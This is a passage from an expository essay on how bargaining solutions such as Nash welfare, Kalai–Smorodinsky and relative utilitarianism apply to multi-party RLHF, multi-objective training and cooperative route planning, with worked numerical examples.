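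Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's account of Harsanyi suggests how a utilitarian would reply, though they were not responding to this argument. Anyone who rejects the weighted sum has to give up one of its premises. Without unanimity, the machine will sometimes choose a policy when another would be better for everyone. Without expected utility, the machine may toss a coin to decide who gets a prize, and its objective may then favour tossing it again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give up expected utility, since they deny that rational agents must maximise it, so they need some other account of how a machine should keep its choices consistent over time. Refusing to compare people's utilities doesn't remove the weights either, since any efficient norm implies some.

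The political objection is weaker against the sum as a moral standard than as a design. A utilitarian can support negotiated norms, markets and vetoes if they lead to better results than a central planner would, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves distinguish the procedure a system follows from the standard by which we judge it. But this reply gives an owner who would lose under the sum no reason to hand over control, and on that point the contractualists have the stronger argument.

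The utilitarian has a stronger case when a decision affects people who are not part of the bargain. If Alice and Bob's robot keeps a neighbour awake, a utilitarian would include the neighbour in the sum from the start, whereas the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions leave the neighbour out unless somebody makes the neighbour a party. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a stricter form of contractualism that would also protect the neighbour, because it requires norms that no stakeholder could reasonably reject, but nobody has yet turned "reasonably reject" into a quantity that a machine could maximise.

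## Training one language-model policy on several parties' feedback

Critch's robot is given Alice's and Bob's utility functions from the start. Companies that train language models have no such functions for the people they serve, so they have to infer how much each group gains from an answer using records of which of two answers somebody preferred. These records also don't show what a group would get without an agreement.

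The usual way to train on such records is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many of these comparisons, so that it tends to score preferred answers higher. They then adjust the language model to write answers that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The ordinary method fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons. If two groups of labellers want different things, the fitted reward mixes their preferences in proportions that nobody chose, and the group that supplies more comparisons counts for more.

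### A separate reward for each party

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, record which party made each comparison, learn a separate reward function for each party, and then choose one policy for all of them. Their main rule is to choose the policy that maximizes Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the parties' expected rewards.

In their example, half of a population gives the answers A, B and C rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. If a developer pools the two groups' comparisons, each answer wins half the time against each of the others, so a single reward model scores all three equally. Sampling noise may then favour A or C, which gives half the population a reward of 0. If the developer models each group's rewards separately, the product of the rewards is 0 for A and C and 1/4 for B, so Nash welfare selects B, as does the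 egalitarian solution. The utilitarian sum is 1 for all three answers, so it doesn't favour any of them.

To learn the rewards, Zhong and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model of choice, in which a party prefers answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(R(a) − R(b)))).

If the rewards differ by 1, the party picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88 per cent. They describe each answer to a prompt by a list of d features, written φ, and assume that party m's reward is a weighted total of these features plus a constant:

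R_m = C₀ + θ_m · φ.

They also assume that the parties' weights have a shared low-rank representation, θ_m = Uα_m. The matrix U is the same for every party and reduces the d features to r underlying qualities, and α_m lists how much party m values each quality. With 1,000 features, 10 parties and three qualities, a developer has to estimate about 3,000 numbers instead of 10,000, and every party's comparisons help to estimate U.

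The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the values of U and all the α_m under which the recorded comparisons are most probable.
2. Around each party's estimate, construct a confidence set of reward functions that fit the data almost as well.
3. For each policy, work out the lowest expected reward that each party could have within its confidence set, and choose the policy with the highest geometric mean of these worst cases.

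The last step guards against answers that look good only because few people have compared them. The developer has a fixed set of comparisons and can't collect more, so the algorithm lowers its estimate of any reward the data leave uncertain. This also changes how much weight each party gets. Nash welfare weights each party by the reciprocal of its reward, so a party gets a larger weight when its comparisons contain little information about a policy's answers, because its worst-case reward is then low.

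Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how far the chosen policy can fall short. If J is true Nash welfare, π* is the best policy and π̂ is the one the algorithm chooses, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ C* √[(r² + (d r² log d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n].

Here M is the number of parties, n is the number of comparisons from each, and ≲ omits a constant factor. Quadrupling n halves the bound. The number of features is divided by M because every party's comparisons help to learn U. C* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the kinds of answer the best policy would give. If people have compared only polite answers and the best policy is blunt, C* is large and the guarantee is weak. Zhong and colleagues also show that no method can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than √(r/n), so their method's guarantee is within a factor of about √r of the best possible.

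The method was tested in a simulation with 24 parties, three prompts and nine possible answers. The parties formed three clusters of eight, each with its own favourite answer, and a fourth answer was a mild compromise. At every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party, the method came closer to the best Nash welfare than one baseline that learned each party's reward separately and two that pooled the comparisons. With 150 comparisons per party, its average error in the estimated rewards was 0.40, against 0.62 for separate learning. With 3,000, it was 0.12, against 0.23. More data did not close the gap for the pooled baselines, because one reward function cannot represent three clusters that disagree.

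The simulation used no language model, and its simulated people chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model assumes, so it tests the mathematics more than it predicts how the method would perform with real labellers. It does support keeping the parties' feedback separate. In a second simulation, one of two parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the other, and pooling the comparisons selected that party's favourite answer, although another answer did better when both parties counted equally. The better answer was preferred only about 51 per cent of the time, but more data from the same sources would not have corrected the result.

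### The constant that comparisons cannot reveal

The comparisons depend only on differences between rewards. If we add 5 to every reward that a party assigns, the model predicts the same choices, so no amount of data can show where that party's zero lies. This doesn't matter for the utilitarian sum, because adding the same amount to every answer leaves their order unchanged. But Nash welfare multiplies the parties' rewards, which makes sense only if each party's scale has a meaningful zero. It is also undefined, or misleading, when some rewards are negative.

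Zhong and colleagues add the constant C₀ to every party's reward to keep all the rewards positive, and they acknowledge that its size can change which policy the method selects. In bargaining terms, C₀ sets the disagreement point, because measuring the shifted rewards from zero assumes that each party would get −C₀ on the original scale if there were no agreement.

The problem doesn't appear in their three-answer example. After adding C₀, the product is (C₀ + 1/2)² for B and C₀(C₀ + 1) for A or C, so B's product is larger by exactly 1/4 whatever C₀ is. Now suppose B is slightly worse for both parties, so that party 1 gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0, and party 2 gives them 0, 0.4 and 1. B's product is then (C₀ + 0.4)², which is larger than C₀(C₀ + 1) only if C₀ is below 0.8. Above that value, the policy gives A or C instead of B.

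| C₀ | Product for A or C | Product for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.81 | B |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 1.44 | Tie |
| 2 | 6 | 5.76 | A or C |

Every row fits the same comparisons equally well, but the rows differ in the proportional loss to a party from getting its least favourite answer. When C₀ is 0, that party gets nothing. When C₀ is 2, it gets 2 instead of 2.4, and the other party's gain makes up for the loss.

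As C₀ grows, Nash welfare turns into the sum. The logarithm of C₀ + R is approximately log C₀ + R/C₀ − R²/(2C₀²) when R is small compared with C₀. Averaging this over the parties and undoing the logarithm gives

Nash welfare ≈ C₀ + average reward − (variance of rewards between parties)/(2C₀).

The first term is the same for every policy. Only the last term penalises inequality, and it approaches zero as C₀ grows. With C₀ at 100, Nash welfare is 100.50 for A and 100.40 for B, almost equal to 100 plus their average rewards. A developer who picks a large C₀ to be safe will in effect be maximising the utilitarian sum.

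The requirement that rewards stay positive pushes in that direction. In their simulation, Zhong and colleagues choose C₀ to be larger in magnitude than the most negative reward that their bounds on the features and weights allow. These bounds are symmetric around zero, so a reward of 1 for A means that C₀ has to exceed 1, and B can't win. But the same preferences could come from features that give party 1 rewards of 0.5, −0.1 and −0.5, and party 2 the same rewards in reverse order. C₀ then only has to exceed 0.5, and B wins until C₀ reaches 1.3. So the choice between a compromise and an extreme answer can depend on how an engineer happened to centre the features.

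A policy that randomises can avoid the dilemma in this example. Tossing a coin between A and C gives each party an expected reward of 0.5, which is better for both than B, and it has the highest Nash welfare for any C₀. But randomising doesn't make C₀ harmless in general. Suppose party 1 gets 3 from A and 0 from C, while party 2 gets 0 from A and 1 from C. If the policy gives answer A with probability p, the product is

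(3p + C₀)(1 − p + C₀),

which is largest at p = 1/2 + C₀/3. With C₀ at 0, each party gets its favourite half the time. With C₀ at 0.75, party 1 gets its favourite three quarters of the time, and from 1.5 upwards it always does.

The same calculation shows that Nash welfare loses its invariance to rescaling when C₀ is fixed at a nonzero value. If party 1's reward for A were 1 instead of 3, p would be 1/2 for every C₀. Multiplying party 1's rewards by 3 leaves p at 1/2 when C₀ is 0, but otherwise shifts the policy in party 1's favour. Keeping the policy the same would require multiplying party 1's C₀ by 3 as well, but Zhong and colleagues use one constant for everyone.

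The scale of a learned reward reflects how consistently a party's labellers choose. If a group picks A over C 88 per cent of the time, its learned rewards for A and C are twice as far apart as those of a group that does so 73 per cent of the time. But labellers may be consistent because they have detailed instructions, or inconsistent because the prompts are hard to judge, so greater consistency doesn't necessarily mean that a party has more at stake.

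C₀ makes less difference in Zhong and colleagues' own simulation than these examples might suggest. They set it at 8.5, but if we ignore the small differences within clusters, the same policy maximises Nash welfare for any C₀ from 4.75, roughly the lowest that their condition allows, to about 18. That policy gives each cluster its favourite answer to one of the three prompts. Above about 18, one cluster gets its favourite answer to two of the prompts, and above about 38, to all three. A developer can run this kind of check before training, and if the best policy is the same for every plausible C₀, the missing zero doesn't matter much.

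### Zero at the worst answer

The first version of the paper, from March 2024, instead set the zero for each party's gain at the reward of the answer that party liked least for each prompt. Adding a constant to one party's rewards then makes no difference, because it raises the rewards of the chosen answer and the worst answer equally. Multiplying one party's rewards by a positive number makes no difference either. In the example with rewards of 0.4 for B, both parties' worst answers have a reward of 0, and the rule selects B.

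But a party's worst answer depends on which answers are on the list. Suppose we add an answer D that is gibberish and has a reward of −1 for both parties. No sensible policy would give it, but it lowers both zeros by 1, so the gains from A are now 2 and 1, and the gains from B are 1.4 each. The product is 2 for A and 1.96 for B, so the policy switches from B, the compromise, to A, an extreme. Nash's independence axiom doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the disagreement point stays fixed, and adding D moves it. A language model can produce very many terrible answers. If developers count all of them, the worst may be so bad that maximizing Nash welfare is again nearly the same as maximizing the sum, with each party's rewards divided by its distance from the worst answer.

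The older rule also measures each party's gain over its worst answer, so a developer has to estimate the reward of that answer. The coverage condition in the paper's first version therefore requires good data on the parties' worst answers as well as on the best policy, while the current version requires it only for the best policy.

The two versions also differ in what the parties bargain over. The first multiplied the parties' gains for each prompt and then averaged the products over prompts. The current one averages each party's reward over the prompts and then multiplies the averages. Suppose there are two prompts, each with one answer worth 1 to party 1 and 0 to party 2, and another worth the reverse. Under the first version, the product is 0 for every answer, so giving party 1 both prompts scores the same as giving each party one. Under the current version, giving each party one prompt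 scores higher, because both parties then average 0.5. The current version treats the prompts as a package, like the two pies in the first section, so a party can give way on one topic in return for another.

In the first version, Zhong and colleagues also discussed an experiment by Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2022), who trained language models to write statements that people with different views could agree on. Utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian objectives led to similar average ratings and did about equally well for the people who dissented most. Zhong and colleagues attributed the similarity to the particular data and objected that the experiment had ignored the zero. The approximation above suggests one way the results could come out similar. If people's ratings all lie well above zero, their geometric mean is close to their average. For ratings of 4 and 6, for example, the geometric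 mean is about 4.9 and the average is 5.

A developer could instead measure gains relative to a specific policy, such as the model before this round of training. Every policy's expected reward contains the same unknown constant, so subtracting the old model's expected reward would cancel it. Adding gibberish to the list would then matter only if the old model sometimes wrote it. But the old model may already favour one party. If it always gives answer C in the example, party 2 starts with its best possible reward, and no policy can raise party 1's reward without making party 2 worse off.

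Zhong and colleagues also study a method that uses no rewards. It looks for a von Neumann winner, a possibly randomised policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, averaged over the parties, against any alternative. The method works even when a party's preferences are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It needs no C₀, but its result is close to that of the sum, and the two agree exactly when there are one or two parties who follow the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. In the example, A beats B 52 per cent of the time, because party 1 prefers A more strongly than party 2 prefers B. C also beats B 52 per cent of the time, so the winner is a mixture of A and C that excludes B, the compromise.

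With three parties the results can differ, because a percentage can't rise above 100 however strong a party's preference is. If one party prefers A by 3 units and two others prefer B by 1 unit each, the sum favours A, but B wins narrowly, with 50.3 per cent. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys several related methods that train a policy to match or beat others in comparisons, including Nash learning from human feedback. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium between two competing policies, so these methods need no disagreement point and don't divide gains between parties.

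### Labelling to steer the policy

Zhong and colleagues assume that labellers report their real preferences. Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). According to Zhong and colleagues, that paper showed that methods for combining several parties' feedback, including this one, need not be strategyproof, meaning a party can sometimes get a policy it prefers by labelling dishonestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found a trade-off between getting honest labels and producing a policy that serves everyone well.

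In the three-answer example, a party can gain by exaggerating its preferences. With C₀ at 0.5, honest labels lead to B. If party 1 tells its labellers to pick A over C 88 per cent of the time instead of 73, and to sharpen their other choices in the same way, the algorithm infers that party 1's rewards for A, B and C are 2, 0.8 and 0. The products become 1.25 for A, 1.17 for B and 0.75 for C, so the policy switches to A. Party 1's true reward rises from 0.4 to 1, while party 2's falls from 0.4 to 0. If party 2 exaggerates equally, the policy goes back to B.

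Each label in this scheme truthfully reports which answer party 1 prefers. The labellers hide only their hesitation, so a developer can't catch them by looking for false answers. Zhong and colleagues limit the size of the weights θ_m, which caps how far such exaggeration can go. Their method also prevents a party from gaining weight merely by submitting more comparisons, as it can when a developer pools all the parties' comparisons.

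Measuring each party's gains from its worst answer blocks this exaggeration, because multiplying all of a party's rewards no longer helps. But it lets a party gain by understating how bad its worst answer is. With the gibberish answer D on the list, A and C tie at a product of 2. If party 1 labels D as no worse than C, the point from which its gains are measured rises from −1 to 0, and its gains become 1 from A, 0.4 from B and 0 from C. The products are then 1, 0.56 and 0, so party 1 gets A for certain. Party 1 claims a better disagreement point by denying that gibberish is especially bad for it, much as a negotiator might pretend not to mind if the talks fail.

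Cai and colleagues treat feedback from conflicting groups as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules under which people do well by telling the truth. They list several recent attempts to make honest labelling worthwhile, including methods that set the parties' weights according to what they report. The incentive to distort labels depends on who does the labelling. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to do so, but a company or ministry may have plenty if it expects the model to answer questions about the organisation.

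### Bargaining over each training step

Nash-MTL, which Aviv Navon and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the Nash solution at a different point in training, to choose each small change to a network. MTL stands for multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once. The method treats the training objectives, such as accuracy and brevity, as the parties to the bargain. Without an agreement, the network stays as it is.

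Each objective i has a gradient gᵢ, the direction of change in the network's parameters that improves it fastest. For a small step d, the improvement is approximately the dot product gᵢ · d. "No update" is the step d = 0, which gives every objective an improvement of 0, so the disagreement point is at the origin. The method fixes the length of the step and looks for the direction that maximises the product of the improvements, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms:

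log(g₁ · d) + log(g₂ · d) + … + log(g_M · d).

At the maximum, the gradient of this expression has to point along d itself, since otherwise we could turn the step slightly and do better without making it longer. The gradient of log(gᵢ · d) is gᵢ/(gᵢ · d). With a suitable choice of length, the best step is therefore

d = α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + α_M g_M, where αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ · d).

These are the reciprocal weights from the first section, with the disagreement utilities set to zero. The weights and the step depend on each other, so the program has to solve for both together at each update.

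If two objectives have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 10), a step (d₁, d₂) improves them by d₁ and 10d₂. For a given step length, the product of these improvements is largest when d₁ and d₂ are equal. The Nash step is therefore (1, 1), which weights the gradients by 1 and 1/10. Adding the gradients without weights gives (1, 10), which points almost entirely towards the second objective. Shortened to the length of the Nash step, it improves the first objective by 0.14 instead of 1, and the second by 14.1 instead of 10.

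Under the Nash step, each objective gets 71 per cent of the largest improvement that a step of that length could give it. With two objectives, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution always selects the same step as the Nash solution. The two gradients can be rescaled to the same length, which makes the problem symmetric, so any rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and affine invariance must choose the direction halfway between them.

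The method is most useful when objectives conflict. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (−6, 8), a step along their sum, (−5, 8), makes the first objective worse. The Nash step points along (1, 2) and improves both. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no step improves both, and the method stops.

This approach would remove the problem of the unknown constant for parties who give feedback by comparing answers. Adding C₀ to a reward function doesn't change its gradient, and multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change the Nash step. A developer could therefore treat each party's learned reward as one objective without choosing a zero point.

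With three or more objectives, the Nash step depends on how the developer divides them up. If one objective has the gradient (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), the Nash step is (1, 1). Adding a third objective with the gradient (1, 0) changes it to (1.41, 1). Splitting "helpfulness" into two nearly identical measures therefore gives it more influence. The Kalai–Smorodinsky step stays at (1, 1), because it equalises each objective's fraction of its maximum gain, regardless of how many objectives share a gradient.

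### Fair steps and the final policy

A series of fair steps can lead to a division that the Nash solution would not choose. In the pie example from the first section, party 1's utility is its share x and party 2's utility is the square root of its share y. The Nash solution gives party 1 two thirds of the pie. Suppose a network's only parameters are x and y, and training starts with almost no pie for either party. Party 1's gradient points along x and party 2's along y. The gradients' lengths don't affect the Nash step, so every step increases the two shares equally, and training stops when each party has half the pie.

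Now suppose the network stores the square root of party 2's share instead of the share itself. It can represent the same divisions, but the steps now raise both parties' utilities equally, and training stops with 61.8 per cent of the pie going to party 1, which happens to be the Kalai–Smorodinsky division. Nash-MTL's result doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, but it does depend on how the network stores its policy, which has nothing to do with fairness between the parties.

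The starting point also affects the result, because each step measures gains from the model's current scores. Suppose two objectives can reach any pair of scores that add up to no more than 1, and each step raises both equally. A model that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts at (0.6, 0) ends at (0.8, 0.2). A model that starts at (0.9, 0.1) stays there, because no step can improve both scores. The method therefore doesn't make up for one objective falling behind earlier in training. In the terms of the second section, Nash-MTL takes the status quo as its disagreement point and updates it after every step.

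Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine ways of combining objectives, including Nash-MTL, by training small open models from the Qwen family to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, Nash-MTL made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, as did the plain weighted sum. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, under the same training procedure, Nash-MTL improved all three, while the weighted sum again lost accuracy. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of rule. Accuracy also fell on all the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models they tried except Qwen3-8B-Base.

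A Nash step is sure to improve every objective only when the step is very small and the gradients are exact, which may explain the result for Qwen2.5. Over a longer step, an objective can rise at first and then fall. The program also estimates each gradient from a sample of the model's answers, and Nash-MTL can magnify errors in those estimates because it gives a weak gradient as much influence as a strong one. This helps when the weak gradient is accurate but hurts when it is mostly noise. Suppose the true gradients are (0.1, 0) and (0, 10), but sampling noise turns the first into (−0.1, 0). The Nash step changes from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), which harms the first objective as much as the correct step would have helped it. The plain sum of the gradients changes only from (0.1, 10) to (−0.1, 10). At equal step lengths, the error does about 70 times as much damage to the first objective under Nash-MTL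 as under the sum.

Lu and Jiang offer a more general explanation of why scores on some objectives fall. They show that a small step towards a higher combined score improves an objective if the two have positive covariance, meaning that among the answers the model currently writes, those that do better on the objective also tend to have higher combined scores. With fixed weights, this covariance is the weighted sum of the objective's covariances with itself and with each of the other objectives. If accuracy has a covariance of 0.20 with itself, −0.15 with brevity and −0.10 with clarity, weights of 1 give a total of −0.05, and accuracy falls. Doubling the weight on accuracy raises the total to 0.15, and accuracy improves. The covariances change as the model changes, so an objective can gain early in training and lose later.

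COVER, a controller built on this idea, raises an objective's weight only when a covariance of this kind drops below a target. On the mathematics problems, final accuracy was 0.435 with COVER, 0.101 below its peak, and 0.358 with the weighted sum, 0.149 below its peak. COVER has no disagreement point and is not presented as a way to divide gains fairly. It protects whichever objective is declining, which may be all a developer wants when the objectives are accuracy and brevity.

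Unlike these objectives, a party can leave. Nash-MTL's disagreement point is the network before the current update, but a party deciding whether to stay will compare the finished model with what it could get elsewhere, perhaps from a model of its own. In the pie example, suppose party 1 has an outside option worth 0.55. Training on the shares x and y improves its position at every step but ends by offering it 0.5, which it will refuse. To prevent this, a developer has to find out what each party could get elsewhere and test the finished policy against it.

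## Agents choosing a joint plan under four rules

When the parties are two vehicles on a map, software can calculate what each would get without an agreement from how long each would take alone. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026) uses this setting to compare the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions with the utilitarian sum.

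Two agents start at the same time from different places, and each wants to reach its own destination as early as possible. The map is a graph of places joined by roads with known travel times. Some places cause a delay, such as a gate that must be opened, and the delay can be shorter if both agents are there together. Suppose a gate takes one agent 10 minutes and two agents 1 minute. An agent that arrives 5 minutes before the other should wait, because it then gets through in 6 minutes instead of 10. Waiting can get an agent to its destination sooner even when it delays the agent at the first gate. In one of Shedlezki and Agmon's examples, an agent that waits leaves the gate at time 8 instead of 7 but reaches its destination at 18 instead of 19.

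### Which plans are stable

Each agent chooses its whole route in advance, including where it will wait. A pair of routes is stable if neither agent could arrive earlier by changing its route while the other kept its own. Shedlezki and Agmon prove that in every stable plan with cooperation, the agents travel separately to a meeting place, stay together for one unbroken stretch, and then part for good. Neither arrives later than it would have alone.

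Both agents must also want to stay together until the planned parting place, and this condition can rule out most of a shared journey. In one example, four gates lie along a road. Agent 2 would like company at all four, but agent 1 does best to turn off after the third. If the plan ends at the third gate, agent 2 does better to turn off after the second. If it ends at the second, agent 1 does better to turn off after the first. The only stable plan is for them to cooperate only at the first gate. In another example, the agents take a detour together because agent 1 would leave at a gate on the direct route. Both would arrive sooner if they could commit to the direct route.

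Every map has at least one stable plan, although that plan may be for the agents to travel separately. Shedlezki and Agmon give an algorithm that lists every stable plan that no other stable plan beats. The list contains at most one plan for each place where the agents could part, so it is short and a computer can compile it quickly even for a large map.

If the agents can't agree on a plan, each takes its own shortest route. An agent's utility is the time it saves compared with travelling alone, so the disagreement point is normally (0, 0). The point is higher if the two routes happen to cross at a gate at the right moment. The software can calculate it from just the map and the two destinations, though an agent could lie about where it is going.

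This disagreement point assumes that the agents would travel separately without an agreement, which is not always a good forecast. On some maps, one agent would do better to join the other on the other's shortest route, which would speed up both of them. But predicting that outcome requires deciding which agent would make the detour, much as the two neighbours had to settle who would water their shared lawn. Assuming that both travel alone avoids that question, but ignores what an agent might get by staying on its own route and waiting for the other to join it.

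### How the rules choose

The agents can also choose between stable plans by lottery, using a random signal that both see. Neither has a reason to ignore the result, because each plan is stable by itself. These lotteries make the feasible set convex, and each rule selects either a single plan or a lottery between two.

Suppose there are two stable plans. Plan A saves 70 minutes for agent 1 and 50 for agent 2, and plan B saves 52 minutes for agent 1 and 60 for agent 2.

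| Rule | Chance of plan B | Average minutes saved by agents 1 and 2 | Total saved | Choice without lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0% | 70 and 50 | 120 | A |
| Nash | 0% | 70 and 50 | 120 | A |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 39% | 63 and 54 | 117 | A |
| Egalitarian | 71% | 57 and 57 | 114 | B |

The Nash solution chooses plan A without mixing in B, because moving from A to B would raise agent 2's saving by 20 per cent but lower agent 1's by 26 per cent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent 90 per cent of the most it could save.

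The sum and the egalitarian solution use time as a common unit, although a minute may matter more to an ambulance than to a delivery van. Counting agent 2's minutes double switches the sum from A to B and the egalitarian solution from mostly B to always A.

### What the study found

Shedlezki and Agmon tested the rules on grid maps from a standard route-planning benchmark. They varied how many places rewarded cooperation, how much time cooperation saved there, how long the journeys were and how far apart the two routes ran. They ran 100 random scenarios for each setting of the first two factors, about 3,500 for journey length and about 2,500 for the distance between routes. At the usual settings, cooperation helped at 70 per cent of places and made the work there ten times as fast.

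The paper reports average times rather than how often the rules chose different plans, but the averages imply an upper limit on how often they did. The rules can differ only when there is more than one stable plan. Comparing the averages for all scenarios with those for scenarios with several stable plans implies that, at the usual settings, about 53 of the 100 scenarios had more than one. When cooperation helped at only 10 per cent of places, just 2 in 100 did. For many pairs of agents, the stability requirement therefore determines the plan, whichever bargaining rule is used.

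For the scenarios with a choice, the next table gives the agents' total travel time as a percentage above the lowest total for any pair of routes, stable or not.

| Plan chosen by | Usual settings | Cooperation 20 times as fast | Shortest journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.6% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Nash | 1.7% | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3.5% | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| Egalitarian | 4.0% | 7.4% | 10.4% |
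| Worst stable plan | 11.2% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| Travelling alone | 173% | 303% | 74% |

The sum has the lowest total by construction, and its excess of 1.6 per cent comes from requiring a stable plan. At the usual settings the Nash solution adds almost nothing to that excess. On the shortest journeys it adds noticeably more, probably because some stable plans there save one agent very little, and the Nash solution gives a large weight to an agent with a small gain. Any of the rules is far better than failing to agree.

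Average journey times were also close. At the usual settings, the agents needed 39.4 per cent of the time they would have needed alone under the sum and the Nash solution, and 40.2 per cent under the other two rules. Shedlezki and Agmon conclude that agents can adopt a shared goal, such as the lowest total time, without giving up much individually.

An average over both agents can't establish that. In the example with plans A and B, the average saving is 60 minutes under the sum and 57 under the egalitarian solution. That difference also looks small, yet agent 1 saves 13 minutes less under the egalitarian solution and agent 2 saves 7 more. Shedlezki and Agmon do not break the savings down by agent, so we can learn a good deal from their results about how much saving is lost under each rule, but little about how the rule divides the gain.

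### Menus without lotteries

Agents often have to choose from a short list of plans that they cannot mix. They may have no random signal that both trust, or everybody may expect the mediator to justify a one-off decision. The feasible set is then a few separate points, so the theorems of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky, which assume a convex set, no longer guarantee a unique answer.

The Nash product still ranks the plans, but two plans can tie. If one saves the agents 60 and 50 minutes and the other saves them 50 and 60, both products are 3,000. A coin toss between them would save each agent 55 minutes on average and raise the product to 3,025.

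The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gain, but there may be no plan that does this. The fractions are 100 per cent for agent 1 and 83 per cent for agent 2 under plan A, and 74 per cent and 100 per cent under plan B. A natural substitute is to choose the plan whose smallest fraction is largest, which here is plan A. With two agents and a convex set of feasible gains, this gives the ordinary Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

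The substitute, the largest-minimum rule, needs a tie-break, as an example in Peitler's *Rational Bargaining* (2024) shows. Two parties can have any utilities between 0 and 1, as long as at least one gets no more than a limit, here set at 0.5. One published extension of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution follows the line towards the ideal point (1, 1) until it leaves the feasible set, and so selects (0.5, 0.5). This is wasteful, because either party could rise to 1 without lowering the other's utility. The smallest fraction is 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), so the largest-minimum rule alone can't reject the wasteful outcome. If the mediator breaks ties by comparing the other party's fraction, it rejects (0.5, 0.5) but still has to choose between (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Those two outcomes also tie for the highest Nash product.

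With a finite menu, adding one plan can abruptly change the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice. Suppose a third stable plan, C, saves agent 1 only 5 minutes but saves agent 2 75 minutes. C is a poor compromise, but it raises agent 2's largest possible gain from 60 to 75. Plan A now gives agent 2 only 67 per cent of that gain, while plan B still gives each agent at least 74 per cent of its largest possible gain. The choice therefore switches from A to B, and agent 1 saves 18 fewer minutes. If lotteries were allowed, adding such a plan would shift the mixture instead of replacing the plan outright. The Nash product still favours A.

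If the same agents meet often, they can take turns instead of drawing lots. Using plan B on two journeys out of five comes very close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky mixture, and neither agent has to trust a random device.

### The objection to coin tosses

Lotteries solve these problems only if a mediator should be willing to use them. As discussed under Harsanyi's theorem, the Nash solution ranks tossing a coin for an indivisible prize above giving it to either person, which no expected-utility maximiser can do. Peitler argues that this disqualifies the Nash solution as a rule for a rational arbitrator, and that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails in the same way.

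He turns the objection into a condition he calls "no benefit of randomization". Any outcome a rule selects without lotteries must still be among its selections when lotteries become available. In the example with the limit of 0.5, the Nash solution selects (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) without lotteries. With lotteries it drops both and selects (0.75, 0.75).

Peitler's alternative is relative utilitarianism, which gives each party a utility of 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at its best outcome, then maximises the sum. He proves that this is the only rule that meets his condition along with the three axioms that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions share (in versions that allow ties), a weakened form of Nash's independence axiom, and the requirement that a rule selecting two outcomes from a convex set must also select every mixture of them.

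Plan A scores 1 + 0.83 = 1.83 and plan B scores 0.74 + 1 = 1.74, so relative utilitarianism selects A. No lottery between the two plans can score higher than A.

Relative utilitarianism still protects against exaggerated utilities, but it does much less to protect the party that gains least. Suppose the only options, on the scale from 0 to 1, are worth (1, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) to parties 1 and 2. Relative utilitarianism selects the first, with a total of 1.1, and leaves party 2 with a tenth of its best outcome. Without lotteries, the Nash solution selects (0.5, 0.5).

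Peitler expects the reply that a coin toss is fair, and argues that its appeal comes from considerations the theory leaves out. People may care about the procedure itself and prefer losing a public toss to losing by decree. The toss then has a higher utility for them than the bare chance of winning, so a rational arbitrator can prefer it. He suggests testing our intuitions by imagining a toss held in secret. A coin also stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, but the theory already assumes an unbiased one. His rule does allow a coin when two outcomes tie, as they do with the indivisible prize.

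He also cites the American Arbitration Association's report that its arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. This is weak support. Arbitrators usually decide for one side because it has the better claim under a contract or the law, and none of these bargaining rules takes such claims into account.

The objection is strongest against an arbitrator that can impose a decision. It is weaker against a mediator that needs consent, because the parties decide whether to take part before they know the result. Someone who expects to get nothing has no reason to accept mediation, but a coin toss gives both parties a reason, even if it takes place in secret. The lottery then carries out an agreement between two people, and it isn't obvious that such an agreement has to resemble one person's preferences.

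Peitler also describes a procedure for reaching his solution when the parties know each other's utilities but the arbitrator does not. Each party proposes an outcome and states what fraction of their best result each party would get from it. If the proposals differ, each party in turn considers the proposal with the highest total of claimed fractions. A party can accept the outcome, or reject it and take a payoff equal to the fraction claimed for that party, which leaves everyone else with only their disagreement utility.

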